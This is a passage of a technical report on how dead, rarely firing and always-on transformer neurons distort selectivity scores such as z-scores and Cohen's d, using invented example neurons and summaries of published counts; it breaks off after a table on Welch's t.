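# Dead, rarely firing and always-on neurons and the selectivity scores they distort in transformers

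## Neurons in a transformer and how they are scored for operations and entities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A large part of a transformer's computation happens in feed-forward layers, whose hidden units researchers call neurons. Each neuron has one number per token, called its activation. Researchers who study how these models work internally often want to know which neurons are associated with an operation, such as addition or "capital of", or with an entity, such as Paris or Barack Obama. They usually compute a selectivity score for every neuron, which measures how much more the neuron responds to one condition than to others, then rank the neurons by score and examine the top ones.

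Some top-ranked neurons may have nothing to do with the condition they are scored for. A dead neuron never activates on a large, varied body of text. A rarely firing neuron activates on a very small share of tokens, and an always-on neuron is active on nearly every token at a nearly constant value. Many scores divide by a neuron's spread or total activity, which can be close to zero for such neurons. Other scores use only the order of the activations, so a gap of 0.001 can count as much as a gap of 3. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of this distortion, which would rank neurons for operations and entities with and without a filter for these three kinds. The evidence comes from similar rankings (for entities, relations, languages and tasks) and from arithmetic that a reader can check by hand.

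### The feed-forward layer

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the standard picture. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. A feed-forward layer takes that vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a function $g$ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$. Without bias terms, this is a sum with one term per neuron:

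$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{in})\,W_{out} = \sum_u n_u\, w_{out,u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{in,u})$$

The activation $n_u$ of neuron $u$ depends on how well $x$ matches the neuron's input weights $w_{in,u}$. The layer multiplies the neuron's output weights $w_{out,u}$ by $n_u$ and adds the result to the residual stream, so a neuron with an activation of 0 contributes nothing for that token.

The function $g$ is also the reason to look at single neurons. Without it, one could rotate the hidden layer arbitrarily and undo the rotation in $W_{out}$ without changing what the model computes, so no hidden unit would mean anything in particular. With $g$ in between, the rotation no longer cancels, which according to Ferrando and colleagues makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. But a model may well spread much of what it represents over many neurons, and a ranking of single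 neurons will not find that.

The choice of $g$ determines what value an inactive neuron takes. The simplest choice is ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which turns every negative input into exactly zero. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, used ReLU in all their models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, could therefore count an OPT neuron as activated whenever its value was not zero, without a threshold.

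Smooth functions have no such clean line. GELU multiplies the input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), contrast it with ReLU as weighting inputs by their magnitude where ReLU gates them by their sign. SiLU, which also goes by the name Swish, multiplies the input by the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Working out a few values makes the difference plain:

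| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −0.000000006 | −0.015 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |

Most current models go a step further and use gated layers. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward layers with three matrices in place of two, so that each neuron has gate weights as well as input and output weights. In the version with SiLU, which Shazeer named SwiGLU, the activation is a product:

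$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w_{gate,u}) \times (x \cdot w_{in,u})$$

Shazeer cut the number of hidden units in the gated layers by a third to keep the comparison fair. They still predicted missing text better than layers with ReLU or GELU alone, a result he credited to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU and describes it as the most widely adopted gated variant. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that most large models use gated layers with SiLU or GELU.

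A product is exactly zero only if one of its factors is zero, which almost never happens with SiLU in the gate. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a gated architecture of 1.5 billion parameters once with ReLU in the gate and once with SiLU. After ReLU, 94.8% of the gate values were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002%, or two in a million, after SiLU. Both models had gates, so the difference came from the function inside the gate.

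Exact zeros still occur in recent models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that uses squared ReLU. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, presented in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), starts from that model's weights, so its neurons presumably still go to zero. These models also divide their feed-forward neurons into groups called experts. For each token, Nemotron 3 Nano runs 6 of 128 experts, plus 2 that are always in use. A neuron in an expert that did not run has no activation for that token, and storing a zero instead makes the neuron seem to fire less often than it does.

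Unlike ReLU neurons, gated neurons can also have strongly negative activations. If the gate factor is 1.76 and the input factor is −1.5, the activation is −2.64. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output weights together leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the sign of the activation is arbitrary. A gated neuron that drops to −3 on every mention of Japan is as good an entity neuron as one that rises to 3, but a ranking based only on high values will miss it.

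Papers define "neuron" differently. Some researchers count each output of the gate, input and output matrices as a separate neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in Llama-2-7B, more than twice the number of hidden units. In this report, a neuron is one hidden unit, and its activation in a gated layer is the gate value, after the activation function, multiplied by the input matrix's output.

### Operations and entities on a grid

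Suppose a neuron is very active when a model completes "The capital of Japan is". The neuron could be responding to Japan or to the question about capitals, and one prompt isn't enough to tell which. A grid of prompts can separate the two. It pairs each of ten countries with each of ten things to ask about a country (its capital, its currency, its continent and so on), which gives 100 prompts. The rows are operations and the columns are entities. An operation neuron's activation depends on the row, regardless of the country, while an entity neuron's activation depends on the column, regardless of the question.

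Each pairing has to make sense, so all the columns here are countries; "the capital of Barack Obama" is not a usable cell. For arithmetic, the rows would be operators and the columns pairs of numbers. Every country occurs exactly once in each row, so a row's average weights all countries equally, and a column's average likewise weights all questions equally.

A further 400 prompts, outside the grid, serve as a baseline for estimating each neuron's usual mean and standard deviation. They are general text with no particular tie to the ten countries or the ten questions.

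Because the grid has a single prompt per cell, the data cannot show whether a neuron that is active in just one cell holds a fact, such as Tokyo being the capital of Japan, or reacted to some quirk of that one sentence. The ten prompts in a row also tend to share words, so a neuron that detects the token "capital" will look like an operation neuron for capitals unless the question is reworded.

Researchers have reported neurons of both kinds. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells" for people and places. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons tied to relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, and tested them on facts about companies and people that were not used in the search.

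Arithmetic is a third, less tidy case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts like "226 − 68 =", replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a different sum, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. For each of the four operators, roughly 45% of the neurons that mattered were unique to that operator. But one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it depends on both the operation and the numbers. In a grid, it would be active in only some cells of the subtraction row. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether such neurons are tied to the operation or to its symbol. They posed the same calculations in symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that was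 important in all three, which suggests these neurons are tied to the operation. Both groups selected neurons by their effect on the answer, not by how selectively they activate.

### From activations to a ranked list

The details differ from study to study, but a ranking by selectivity generally goes like this.

1. Record the activations. Run every prompt through the model and store each neuron's value at a chosen token. Yona and colleagues take the last token of the entity's name, whereas Liu and colleagues average over all the tokens of the prompt. The choice is not innocent. A neuron at 3 on one token out of five, and at 0 on the others, has an average of 0.6.

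2. Average by condition. In the grid this gives ten row means and ten column means per neuron, each resting on ten numbers, plus a mean and a standard deviation from the baseline prompts. Some researchers first throw out the prompts that the model answers wrongly, as Liu and colleagues do. With one prompt per cell, each discarded prompt leaves a hole in the grid.

3. Score. A formula turns these numbers into one selectivity score for each neuron and each condition.

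4. Sort all the neurons, usually from all layers together, by their score for one condition. The grid produces twenty such lists, ten for operations and ten for entities.

5. Keep the top. Yona and colleagues keep a single neuron as the candidate for each entity, and Liu and colleagues keep 3,000 for each relation.

Odd neurons cause problems in the last two steps, mostly because a model has so many neurons. The 1.5-billion-parameter model of Lomeli and colleagues has 28 layers with 8,960 hidden units each, or 250,880 neurons. If one neuron in a thousand gets an extremely high score for a bad reason, that makes about 250 neurons, easily enough to fill the part of the list that anyone reads. They would barely change an average over all the neurons, but sorting puts them together at the top. And because the procedure always keeps a fixed number of neurons, it returns a top neuron for every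 condition, even when the model has no neuron selective for that condition.

### Five invented neurons

A score's behaviour is easiest to see on neurons whose activations are known in advance, so the five neurons below and their numbers are invented.

D is dead. Its activation is 0 on all 100 prompts of the grid and on all 400 baseline prompts.

Neuron R fires rarely. Its activation is 0 on every baseline prompt, and it fires on only one prompt in the grid, at 0.5. That prompt is in both a row and a column, so R is a candidate for both an operation and an entity based on a single prompt.

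Neuron C is always on. Its activation averages 2.000 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and it is 0.004 higher on the ten prompts of one operation. That shift is four times the standard deviation, but it changes what the neuron adds to the residual stream by only 0.2%, which probably matters little to the model.

Neuron E is a genuine entity neuron. Its activation is about 3 on the ten prompts for one entity, a country, and 0 on the rest of the grid. It also fires at about the same strength on 2 of the 400 baseline prompts, which is expected if the country occasionally appears in general text.

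Neuron O is a more typical example of a real operation neuron. It averages 1.0 on one operation and 0.3 on all other prompts, including the baseline ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It is always active, and its value on a single prompt can easily be misleading.

A good ranking should find E and O. The averages from step two look like this:

| Neuron | Baseline mean (standard deviation) | Row means | Column means |
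|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 (0) | 0 in all ten | 0 in all ten |
| R | 0 (0) | 0.05 in one, 0 in the rest | 0.05 in one, 0 in the rest |
| C | 2.000 (0.001) | 2.004 in one, 2.000 in the rest | 2.0004 in all ten |
| E | 0.015 (0.21) | 0.3 in all ten | 3 in one, 0 in the rest |
| O | 0.3 (0.3) | 1.0 in one, 0.3 in the rest | 0.37 in all ten |

The exact zeros of neurons D, R and E are typical of a ReLU model such as OPT. In a SwiGLU model, those activations would instead be very close to zero, and the baseline standard deviations that the table lists as 0 would be small but nonzero.

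Sorting neurons by the difference between their best row or column and the others is unreliable when the neurons have different scales. It works for these five, ranking E first (3), then O (0.7), R (0.05), C (0.004) and D (0). But Yona and colleagues note that activations in real transformers vary widely across layers and neurons. If a neuron has no selectivity and a standard deviation of 10, the mean of ten of its values typically differs from the true mean by about 3.2 (10 divided by the square root of 10) through chance alone, which is as large as E's whole response.

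Researchers rescale activations in three main ways. Standardised scores, such as the z-score and Cohen's d, divide a difference in activation by a standard deviation. Ratio and entropy scores measure how far a neuron's activity concentrates in a few conditions, as language activation probability entropy (LAPE) does for languages. Rank-based scores, such as average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, order prompts by a neuron's activation and measure how well the target prompts rank above the others.

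## How many neurons are dead, rarely active or always on

The OPT models have enough dead neurons to distort a ranking of neurons. Voita and colleagues ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded which neurons were ever non-zero. The text included Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, mathematics problems, court opinions, medical abstracts and the proceedings of the European Parliament. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at zero on all of this text.

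Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons also fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the layers there with the most dead neurons were also the ones whose live neurons fired least. *PowerInfer* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, where less than 1% of the neurons in the first 24 of 48 layers become active. Removing only the dead neurons therefore still leaves early layers full of neurons whose scores are based on very few activations.

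Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of shallow patterns, such as particular words, so a large model has enough neurons to give a pattern its own. Later layers handle finer meanings, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to respond to many of them and fires more often. This explains rarely firing neurons better than dead ones, unless the dead neurons respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens, which Voita and colleagues leave open as a possibility.

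The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, although both smaller and larger OPT models do. This is probably because it applies layer normalisation (a step that rescales the running vector) after each attention and feed-forward block, while all the other sizes apply it before, but Voita and colleagues did not train the same model both ways to check. Whatever the cause, a model's size and activation function are not enough to predict how many dead neurons it has.

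### Neurons that respond to position

Some OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text and hardly at all to what the token is. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position (how much knowing one reveals about the other) in texts of 2,048 tokens. Some of these neurons fire only before or only after a certain position. Others switch on and off at intervals, and in the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover all the positions. The largest models have no neurons of this alternating type. Voita and colleagues also noticed neurons that never fire beyond the first few positions. Many neurons fire mostly on the special token that marks the beginning of a text.

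Such neurons can rank highly just because prompts differ in length. For example, a neuron that fires only on the first eight tokens of any text is active 0.4% of the time on texts of 2,048 tokens, so it looks like a rarely firing neuron. Suppose that, in the grid of countries and questions, the prompts about capitals end at the sixth token and all the others end at the tenth. If the researcher records the last token, this neuron is on for every capital prompt and off for all the others. It looks like a perfect operation neuron for capitals, even though it responds only to token position.

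Averaging over tokens does not solve the problem, because the average can still depend on prompt length. For example, a neuron with a value of 6 on the first token and 0 elsewhere averages 1.0 over six tokens and 0.6 over ten. Leaving out the first token removes this particular difference, and using prompts of equal length removes both this difference and the original problem. Filtering out dead neurons removes neither, since these neurons do fire.

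### When to call a neuron dead

No amount of text can prove that a neuron never fires, but it can put a limit on how often it does. Suppose a neuron fires on a share $p$ of all tokens, and that the tokens in the sample are independent of each other. The chance that it stays silent on all $N$ of them is $(1-p)^N$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest firing rate that is still reasonably compatible with silence:

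$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 20 million tokens, $p$ is about 1.5 in 10 million. OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so a neuron that fired at this rate would have been active about 27,000 times during training, which may well be enough to learn the name of an obscure politician. The bound is much weaker for small samples. Neuron D, the invented dead neuron, and R, which fires rarely, are both silent on 400 baseline prompts, but this shows only that each fires on no more than about 0.75% of such prompts.

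The bound looks tighter than it is because it assumes that tokens are independent. A neuron for a certain football club may fire fifty times in one article and then not again for thousands of articles. If texts are the independent units, 20 million tokens in pieces of 2,048 amount to only about 9,800 texts, and a silent neuron could still fire in one text out of 3,300. The bound also holds only for the kind of text in the sample, so silence across 20 million tokens of English news is not evidence that a neuron for Python errors is dead. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) deals with this by labelling silent neurons as dead on a named sample, and treats a large share of them as a possible sign that the sample is unrepresentative.

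The number of units that seem dead in a sparse autoencoder also depends on how many tokens are checked. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a large dictionary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that counting the latents that stay silent in a single batch is a noisy measure, because it often marks rare but meaningful latents as dead. Its main count covers 10,000 training steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens. A single token is even less reliable for identifying dead neurons. In *Sharing Matters* (2024), which compares neurons across languages and tasks, fewer than 0.8% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive on every token of an input.

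Even a small sample can help identify neurons that a model doesn't need. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer ReLU transformer with 32,768 neurons per layer for 1 million steps. At step 50,000, they found that about 30% of the neurons stayed at zero throughout one batch of 8,192 tokens. They then masked these neurons, holding them at zero for the rest of training, which they describe as the final 90% of the run, although their step counts make it 95%. The model's accuracy was not statistically different from that of a model without the mask, but performance collapsed when they masked the same share of neurons at random.

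By the 3/N bound, a neuron silent on 8,192 tokens could still fire as often as once in 2,700 tokens, so many of the masked neurons were probably not dead. The model still worked without them, but the other neurons had 950,000 training steps to take over any function they had, and an average over web text would barely change if the model lost its knowledge of one minor town. The result supports treating silent neurons as expendable as a group, but it is weaker evidence about any single neuron. It does not show that removing these neurons from a finished model would be harmless.

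In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, 12.2% of the neurons were silent in the first batch of training and active by the end. In the first layer, 83.8% were active in the first batch and silent by the end. Very few neurons fell silent in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, so Wild and Anderson doubt the usual explanation, that large updates silence neurons by accident.

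### Counts in newer models

More recent counts show that the share of dead neurons depends heavily on how a model was trained. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU in the gate and a small penalty on activation size to make most activations zero. They counted a neuron as dead if it stayed at zero for a whole training step of about 1 million tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty they recommend, over 30% of neurons were dead on average across layers, and larger penalties produced more dead neurons.

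They then tried to revive the dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into their gate weights after every step. The dead neurons almost disappeared, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 46.6%. Yet the number of neurons active on a typical token stayed the same, at 29 out of 5,632 per layer. Almost all of a model's neurons can therefore be inactive on any given token even when hardly any are dead, because thousands of them fire only rarely.

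Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, uses GELU in its gate, so a search for exact zeros would find nothing. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, instead fed the model text with its weights frozen and tracked the activations and the gradients, which indicate how training would change each weight. They called a neuron dead if its activations were below 5% of the typical size in its layer and its share of a weight update was below 1% of the average for both its gate weights and its input weights.

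About 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1 met these conditions, or 1.1%. These dead neurons made up a large share of the early layers, but less than 0.1% of any layer after layer ten. Dewulf and colleagues repeated the count on four datasets of web text, code and mathematics, and at least 99.7% of the dead neurons were the same each time. The dead neurons therefore probably don't respond only to, say, code missing from the web text, though they could still respond to something rare in all four datasets.

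Even 1.1% is almost twice the 3,000 neurons that Liu and colleagues keep for each relation.

Dewulf and colleagues attribute the deaths to Muon, the optimiser with which Essential AI trained Rnj-1. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients of a weight matrix, $M$, with one row per neuron. It splits $M$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of the different directions in the matrix, and then uses $UV^\top$ as the update, so that all directions count equally. But the rows need not count equally. The squared length of row $i$ in the update, which they call its leverage, obeys

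$$\ell_i \le \frac{\lVert M_i \rVert^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $M_i$ is the neuron's row of averaged gradients and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the strengths in $\Sigma$. Unless $\sigma_{\min}$ is itself tiny, a neuron with small gradients gets small updates. It then learns slowly, contributes little and keeps getting small gradients.

This can only happen in matrices with more rows than columns, which is the usual shape of the gate and input matrices. Dewulf and colleagues tested the idea on Laguna-XS.2, a recent model that its developers also trained with Muon. About 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons (28.6%) were dead in its first layer, which is an ordinary feed-forward layer. The researchers found no dead neurons in the later layers, which consist of many small experts whose matrices have fewer rows than columns.

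In their own training runs, forcing all rows of the update to the same length prevented the deaths, which is good evidence that Muon was the cause in those runs. They also saw the problem in models with squared ReLU, the activation function in Nemotron 3 Nano. The evidence is weaker for Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, because neither model has a version trained with another optimiser for comparison. Muon is also not the only cause of dead neurons. Wild and Anderson, and Cetin and colleagues, found them in models trained with AdamW, the older standard optimiser. Learning rate matters too. At a third of the usual rate, the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model kept 37.4% of its neurons in use on a batch, up from 13.3%.

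The percentages from these studies are hard to compare because each group searched a different amount of text and Dewulf and colleagues did not look for zeros. The third column below gives the highest firing rate that the 3/N bound allows for a neuron that never fired in the text searched.

| Study and model | Test for a dead neuron | A silent neuron may still fire on | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
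| Voita and colleagues, OPT with 66 billion parameters | Zero on over 20 million tokens | 1 token in 6.7 million | Over 70% in some early layers, none in the second half |
| Wild and Anderson, six-layer ReLU model | Zero on 8,192 tokens | 1 token in 2,700 | 87% in the first layer, 4% in the last |
| Cetin and colleagues, gated ReLU model with penalty | Zero on about 1 million tokens | 1 token in 350,000 | Over 30% on average |
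| Dewulf and colleagues, Rnj-1 | Small activations and small updates | No bound | 1.1% overall, under 0.1% per layer after layer ten |
| Dewulf and colleagues, first layer of Laguna-XS.2 | Small activations and small updates | No bound | 28.6% |

### What "active" means without exact zeros

Counting any nonzero value as active worked for OPT, but it doesn't work with SiLU in the gate. When Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model without the penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were nonzero on a token with ReLU, but all 5,632 were with SiLU, so this rule would count every neuron in the SiLU model as always active.

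Researchers have to choose some other threshold, and the choice can change the result a lot. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an older model with GELU and no gates, on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He counted a neuron as firing when its value was more than 0.1 from zero. One neuron fired on 70.9% of tokens, but its values fell into two clusters, a large one around 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. With a threshold of 1.0, between the clusters, the same neuron fired on 11.3% of tokens. Whether it counts as fairly selective therefore depends on the threshold, though here the gap between the clusters gave Balogh a good reason to use 1.0.

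Another common convention is to count any positive value as active. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) uses it for models with SwiGLU, reasoning that their activation functions resemble ReLU. The convention matches ReLU when applied to the gate value alone, but the sign of the full activation is arbitrary. A neuron whose full activation is positive on 5% of tokens and negative on the rest has an activation frequency of 5%. Flipping the signs of its input and output weights changes that frequency to 95% without changing the model's output.

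Real neurons take both positive and negative values. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes one that reaches 2.76 on code with comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817.

The sign of the gate value is also an unreliable test for inactive neurons, because SiLU can return values as low as about −0.28. If the gate value is −0.28 and the input factor is −7, the activation is 1.96, which is substantial even though the neuron would be counted as inactive. Gerstner and Schütze report neurons for which these weakly negative gate values clearly matter, so treating SiLU as a slightly rounded ReLU can lead to mistakes.

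Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested how much models rely on this region. The pre-activation is the input to the activation function, which in gated models means the gate value before SiLU. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they picked the 1% of neurons whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve and set only those neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. All three models got much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, though Qwen3 declined less than the others. The same change to a random 1% of neurons had little effect.

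They also applied the change to the neurons whose pre-activations were closest to a bell curve, adding neurons until the models predicted general text as badly as they had with the special 1% changed. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen3, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral, and it did little damage to grammar. The negative region is therefore much more important in some neurons than in others, and the result from the special 1% does not carry over to a typical neuron. The result still shows that a neuron can matter when it is below zero, so in a model with SiLU or GELU, a neuron that never goes above zero may have a large effect.

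Measures of activation size avoid part of the problem because they treat −3 and 3 the same. Dewulf and colleagues compared each neuron's root mean square activation with those of other neurons in the same layer, but they still had to choose the 5% threshold. An activation frequency for a gated model means little unless researchers report which value they recorded, whether they counted negative values and what threshold they used.

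### Always-on neurons

*H₂O* (2023), a paper on saving memory during text generation, reports that a small number of neurons in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model are active on nearly every token of Wikipedia text, while most are rarely active. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the frequently active neurons are largely the same on Wikipedia, newspaper text and Amazon reviews. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, the most active tenth of the first-layer neurons in use in a text fired on at least about 95% of its tokens. The corresponding figure for the fifth layer was 3.7%.

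A neuron can account for a large share of a model's activity and still be off most of the time, so counting the busiest neurons can greatly overstate how many are always on. *PowerInfer* sorts neurons into "hot" ones, which account for most activity, and "cold" ones. Its hot group makes up 26% of the neurons in OPT's 30-billion-parameter model and 69% in a version of Llama 2 with SwiGLU. If neurons fire on 1% of tokens on average, and a quarter of them produce 80% of all firings, that quarter fires on about 3% of tokens. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found a clear concentration of this kind in some layers of models with about 7 billion parameters but not in models with 1 billion, and offers no firm explanation for the difference.

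C, the invented always-on neuron, is a problem because it is active on every token and its value barely changes. A neuron that is active on every token but ranges from 0.5 to 5 does not cause the same problem, and firing counts cannot distinguish the two. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* points out that an always-on ReLU neuron acts as a linear function on the sample, so its value can still vary with its input. Finding neurons like C would require the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on general text, which the frequency counts do not provide.

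Balogh describes seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fire on over 75% of tokens, each much more often on some kinds of words than on others. One responds to currencies, dates and names but not to abstract adjectives. He chose these seven partly because they vary in this way, so we can't use them to estimate how common steady neurons are.

Some evidence suggests that frequently firing neurons matter to the model. *H₂O* trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and removed every neuron that fired on more than 20% of tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 19.32 to 31.78. Brief retraining on 1% of the data brought it back to 19.86. The 20% cut-off includes many neurons that are off most of the time, and without a comparison that removes the same number of random neurons, we can't tell how much of the increase in perplexity was due to the removed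 neurons firing often.

Sparse autoencoder latents are not neurons of the model, so counts of always-on latents are separate from counts of always-on neurons. Training pushes latents to be off most of the time, so one that fires often stands out. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, many of them on 10% to 50%. They removed the directions these latents represent from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had almost no frequently firing latents, so the original ones reflected something in the model rather than a by-product of training the autoencoder. Some of them track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track part of speech.

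In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found latents that are much closer to always on, in an autoencoder for the part of a model that processes images. Out of about 65,000 latents, 10 were among the 20 strongest for every image. Setting these 10 to zero changed the model's accuracy on questions about objects in images only from 84.6% to 84.7%, but setting latents specific to an image to zero cut it to 63.1%. The 10 latents were still not constant, since Lyu and colleagues describe their values as large and noticeably fluctuating.

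## Standardised scores: dividing by a standard deviation close to zero

Researchers divide by a standard deviation because the raw size of a difference in activations is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU model, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doubles all its activations without changing the model's output. The difference and the standard deviation both double, so their ratio stays the same. However, dividing causes problems when the standard deviation is close to zero.

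### Three formulas

The baseline z-score compares an activation $x$ with the neuron's usual behaviour on general text:

$$z(x) = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on the baseline prompts. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) is a small constant, often one millionth, that prevents division by zero. A condition's score is the average of $z$ over its prompts.

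Cohen's d and Welch's t compare two groups of prompts directly:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}, \qquad t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

The groups have means $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts. Some versions of d give the larger group more weight.

For a fixed difference, all three scores grow as the standard deviation shrinks. A difference of 0.01 gives a z-score or a d of 0.1 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and of 10 when it is 0.001. At a standard deviation of zero, the z-score reaches its maximum of 0.01 divided by epsilon, or 10,000. The other two scores have no upper limit unless researchers add an epsilon to their denominators as well.

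Welch's t also grows with the number of prompts. For two groups of $n$ prompts each, it equals $d\sqrt{n/2}$. A d of 0.1 gives a t of 0.22 with ten prompts per group. With a thousand per group, the same d gives a t of 2.2, which is statistically significant by the usual standard.

### Baseline z-scores of the five neurons

With epsilon at one millionth, the five invented neurons get these scores for their best row or column of ten prompts:

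| Neuron | Difference from baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (fires rarely) | 0.05 | 0 | 50,000 |
| E (entity neuron) | 2.985 | 0.21 | 14 |
| C (always on) | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4.0 |
| O (operation neuron) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| D (dead) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R ranks first by a huge margin because it fired once. Its score is 0.05 divided by epsilon, so an epsilon ten times larger would cut it to 5,000. D also has a standard deviation of zero, but its difference is zero too, so it ranks at the bottom. A filter that removes only dead neurons would therefore remove D, which is harmless here, and leave R at the top.

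Without epsilon, R's score is infinite and D's is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Python library NumPy sorts undefined scores after all other values, so a program that sorts in ascending order and reads from the end will find the dead neurons first.

R scores so high only because it happened not to fire on any of the 400 baseline prompts. If it had fired at 0.5 on one of them, its baseline standard deviation would be 0.025 and its score would be about 2. It is common for a neuron to be silent throughout a baseline by chance. One that fires on one prompt in a thousand has a 67% chance of not firing on any of 400 prompts, though only a 2% chance with 4,000.

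R's score would be less extreme in a SwiGLU model, but R would still score higher than E if R's baseline standard deviation were below about 0.0035.

C is a different problem, because epsilon barely affects its score. The z-score correctly shows that a shift of 0.004 is unusual for C, but it doesn't measure how little that shift changes C's output. O's shift is 175 times larger, yet O ranks lower because its activation varies more from prompt to prompt.

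Scoring each neuron by its highest z-score, instead of an average over prompts, favours rare firing even more. If a neuron fires once among $N$ tokens, and the mean and standard deviation come from those same tokens, its z-score at that token is $\sqrt{N-1}$, however strongly it fired. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 100, the highest z-score possible in a sample of that size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses the maximum z-score to select units of a sparse autoencoder for further analysis. Those units should fire rarely, so favouring rare firing makes some sense there, but the score does not distinguish a rare and meaningful unit from one that fired once by accident.

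### When the standard deviation comes from the same prompts

R's score explodes because the standard deviation comes from prompts on which R never fired. Welch's t, computed on the grid alone, does not have this problem. Suppose a neuron fires at strength $a$ on one of the $n$ prompts in a condition and is 0 on all other prompts. The condition's mean is $a/n$, and its variance is $a^2/n$. The variance of the other group is zero, so

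$$t = \frac{a/n}{\sqrt{(a^2/n)/n}} = \frac{a/n}{a/n} = 1$$

Both $a$ and $n$ cancel out. One firing gives a t of exactly 1, whether its strength is 0.5 or 500, because it raises the standard deviation along with the mean. For each of the five neurons, the table below compares the best condition with the other 90 prompts of the grid. It assumes that E's ten values for its country have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that C and O vary as much in the grid as in the baseline.

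| Neuron | Cohen's d | Welch's t |
|---|---|---|
| E | 8.5 | 19 |
| C | 4.0 | 12 |
| O | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| R | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| D | undefined | undefined |

R no longer causes a problem, but C still scores higher than O. This happens whichever set of prompts the researcher uses, because C's standard deviation is tiny on all of them.

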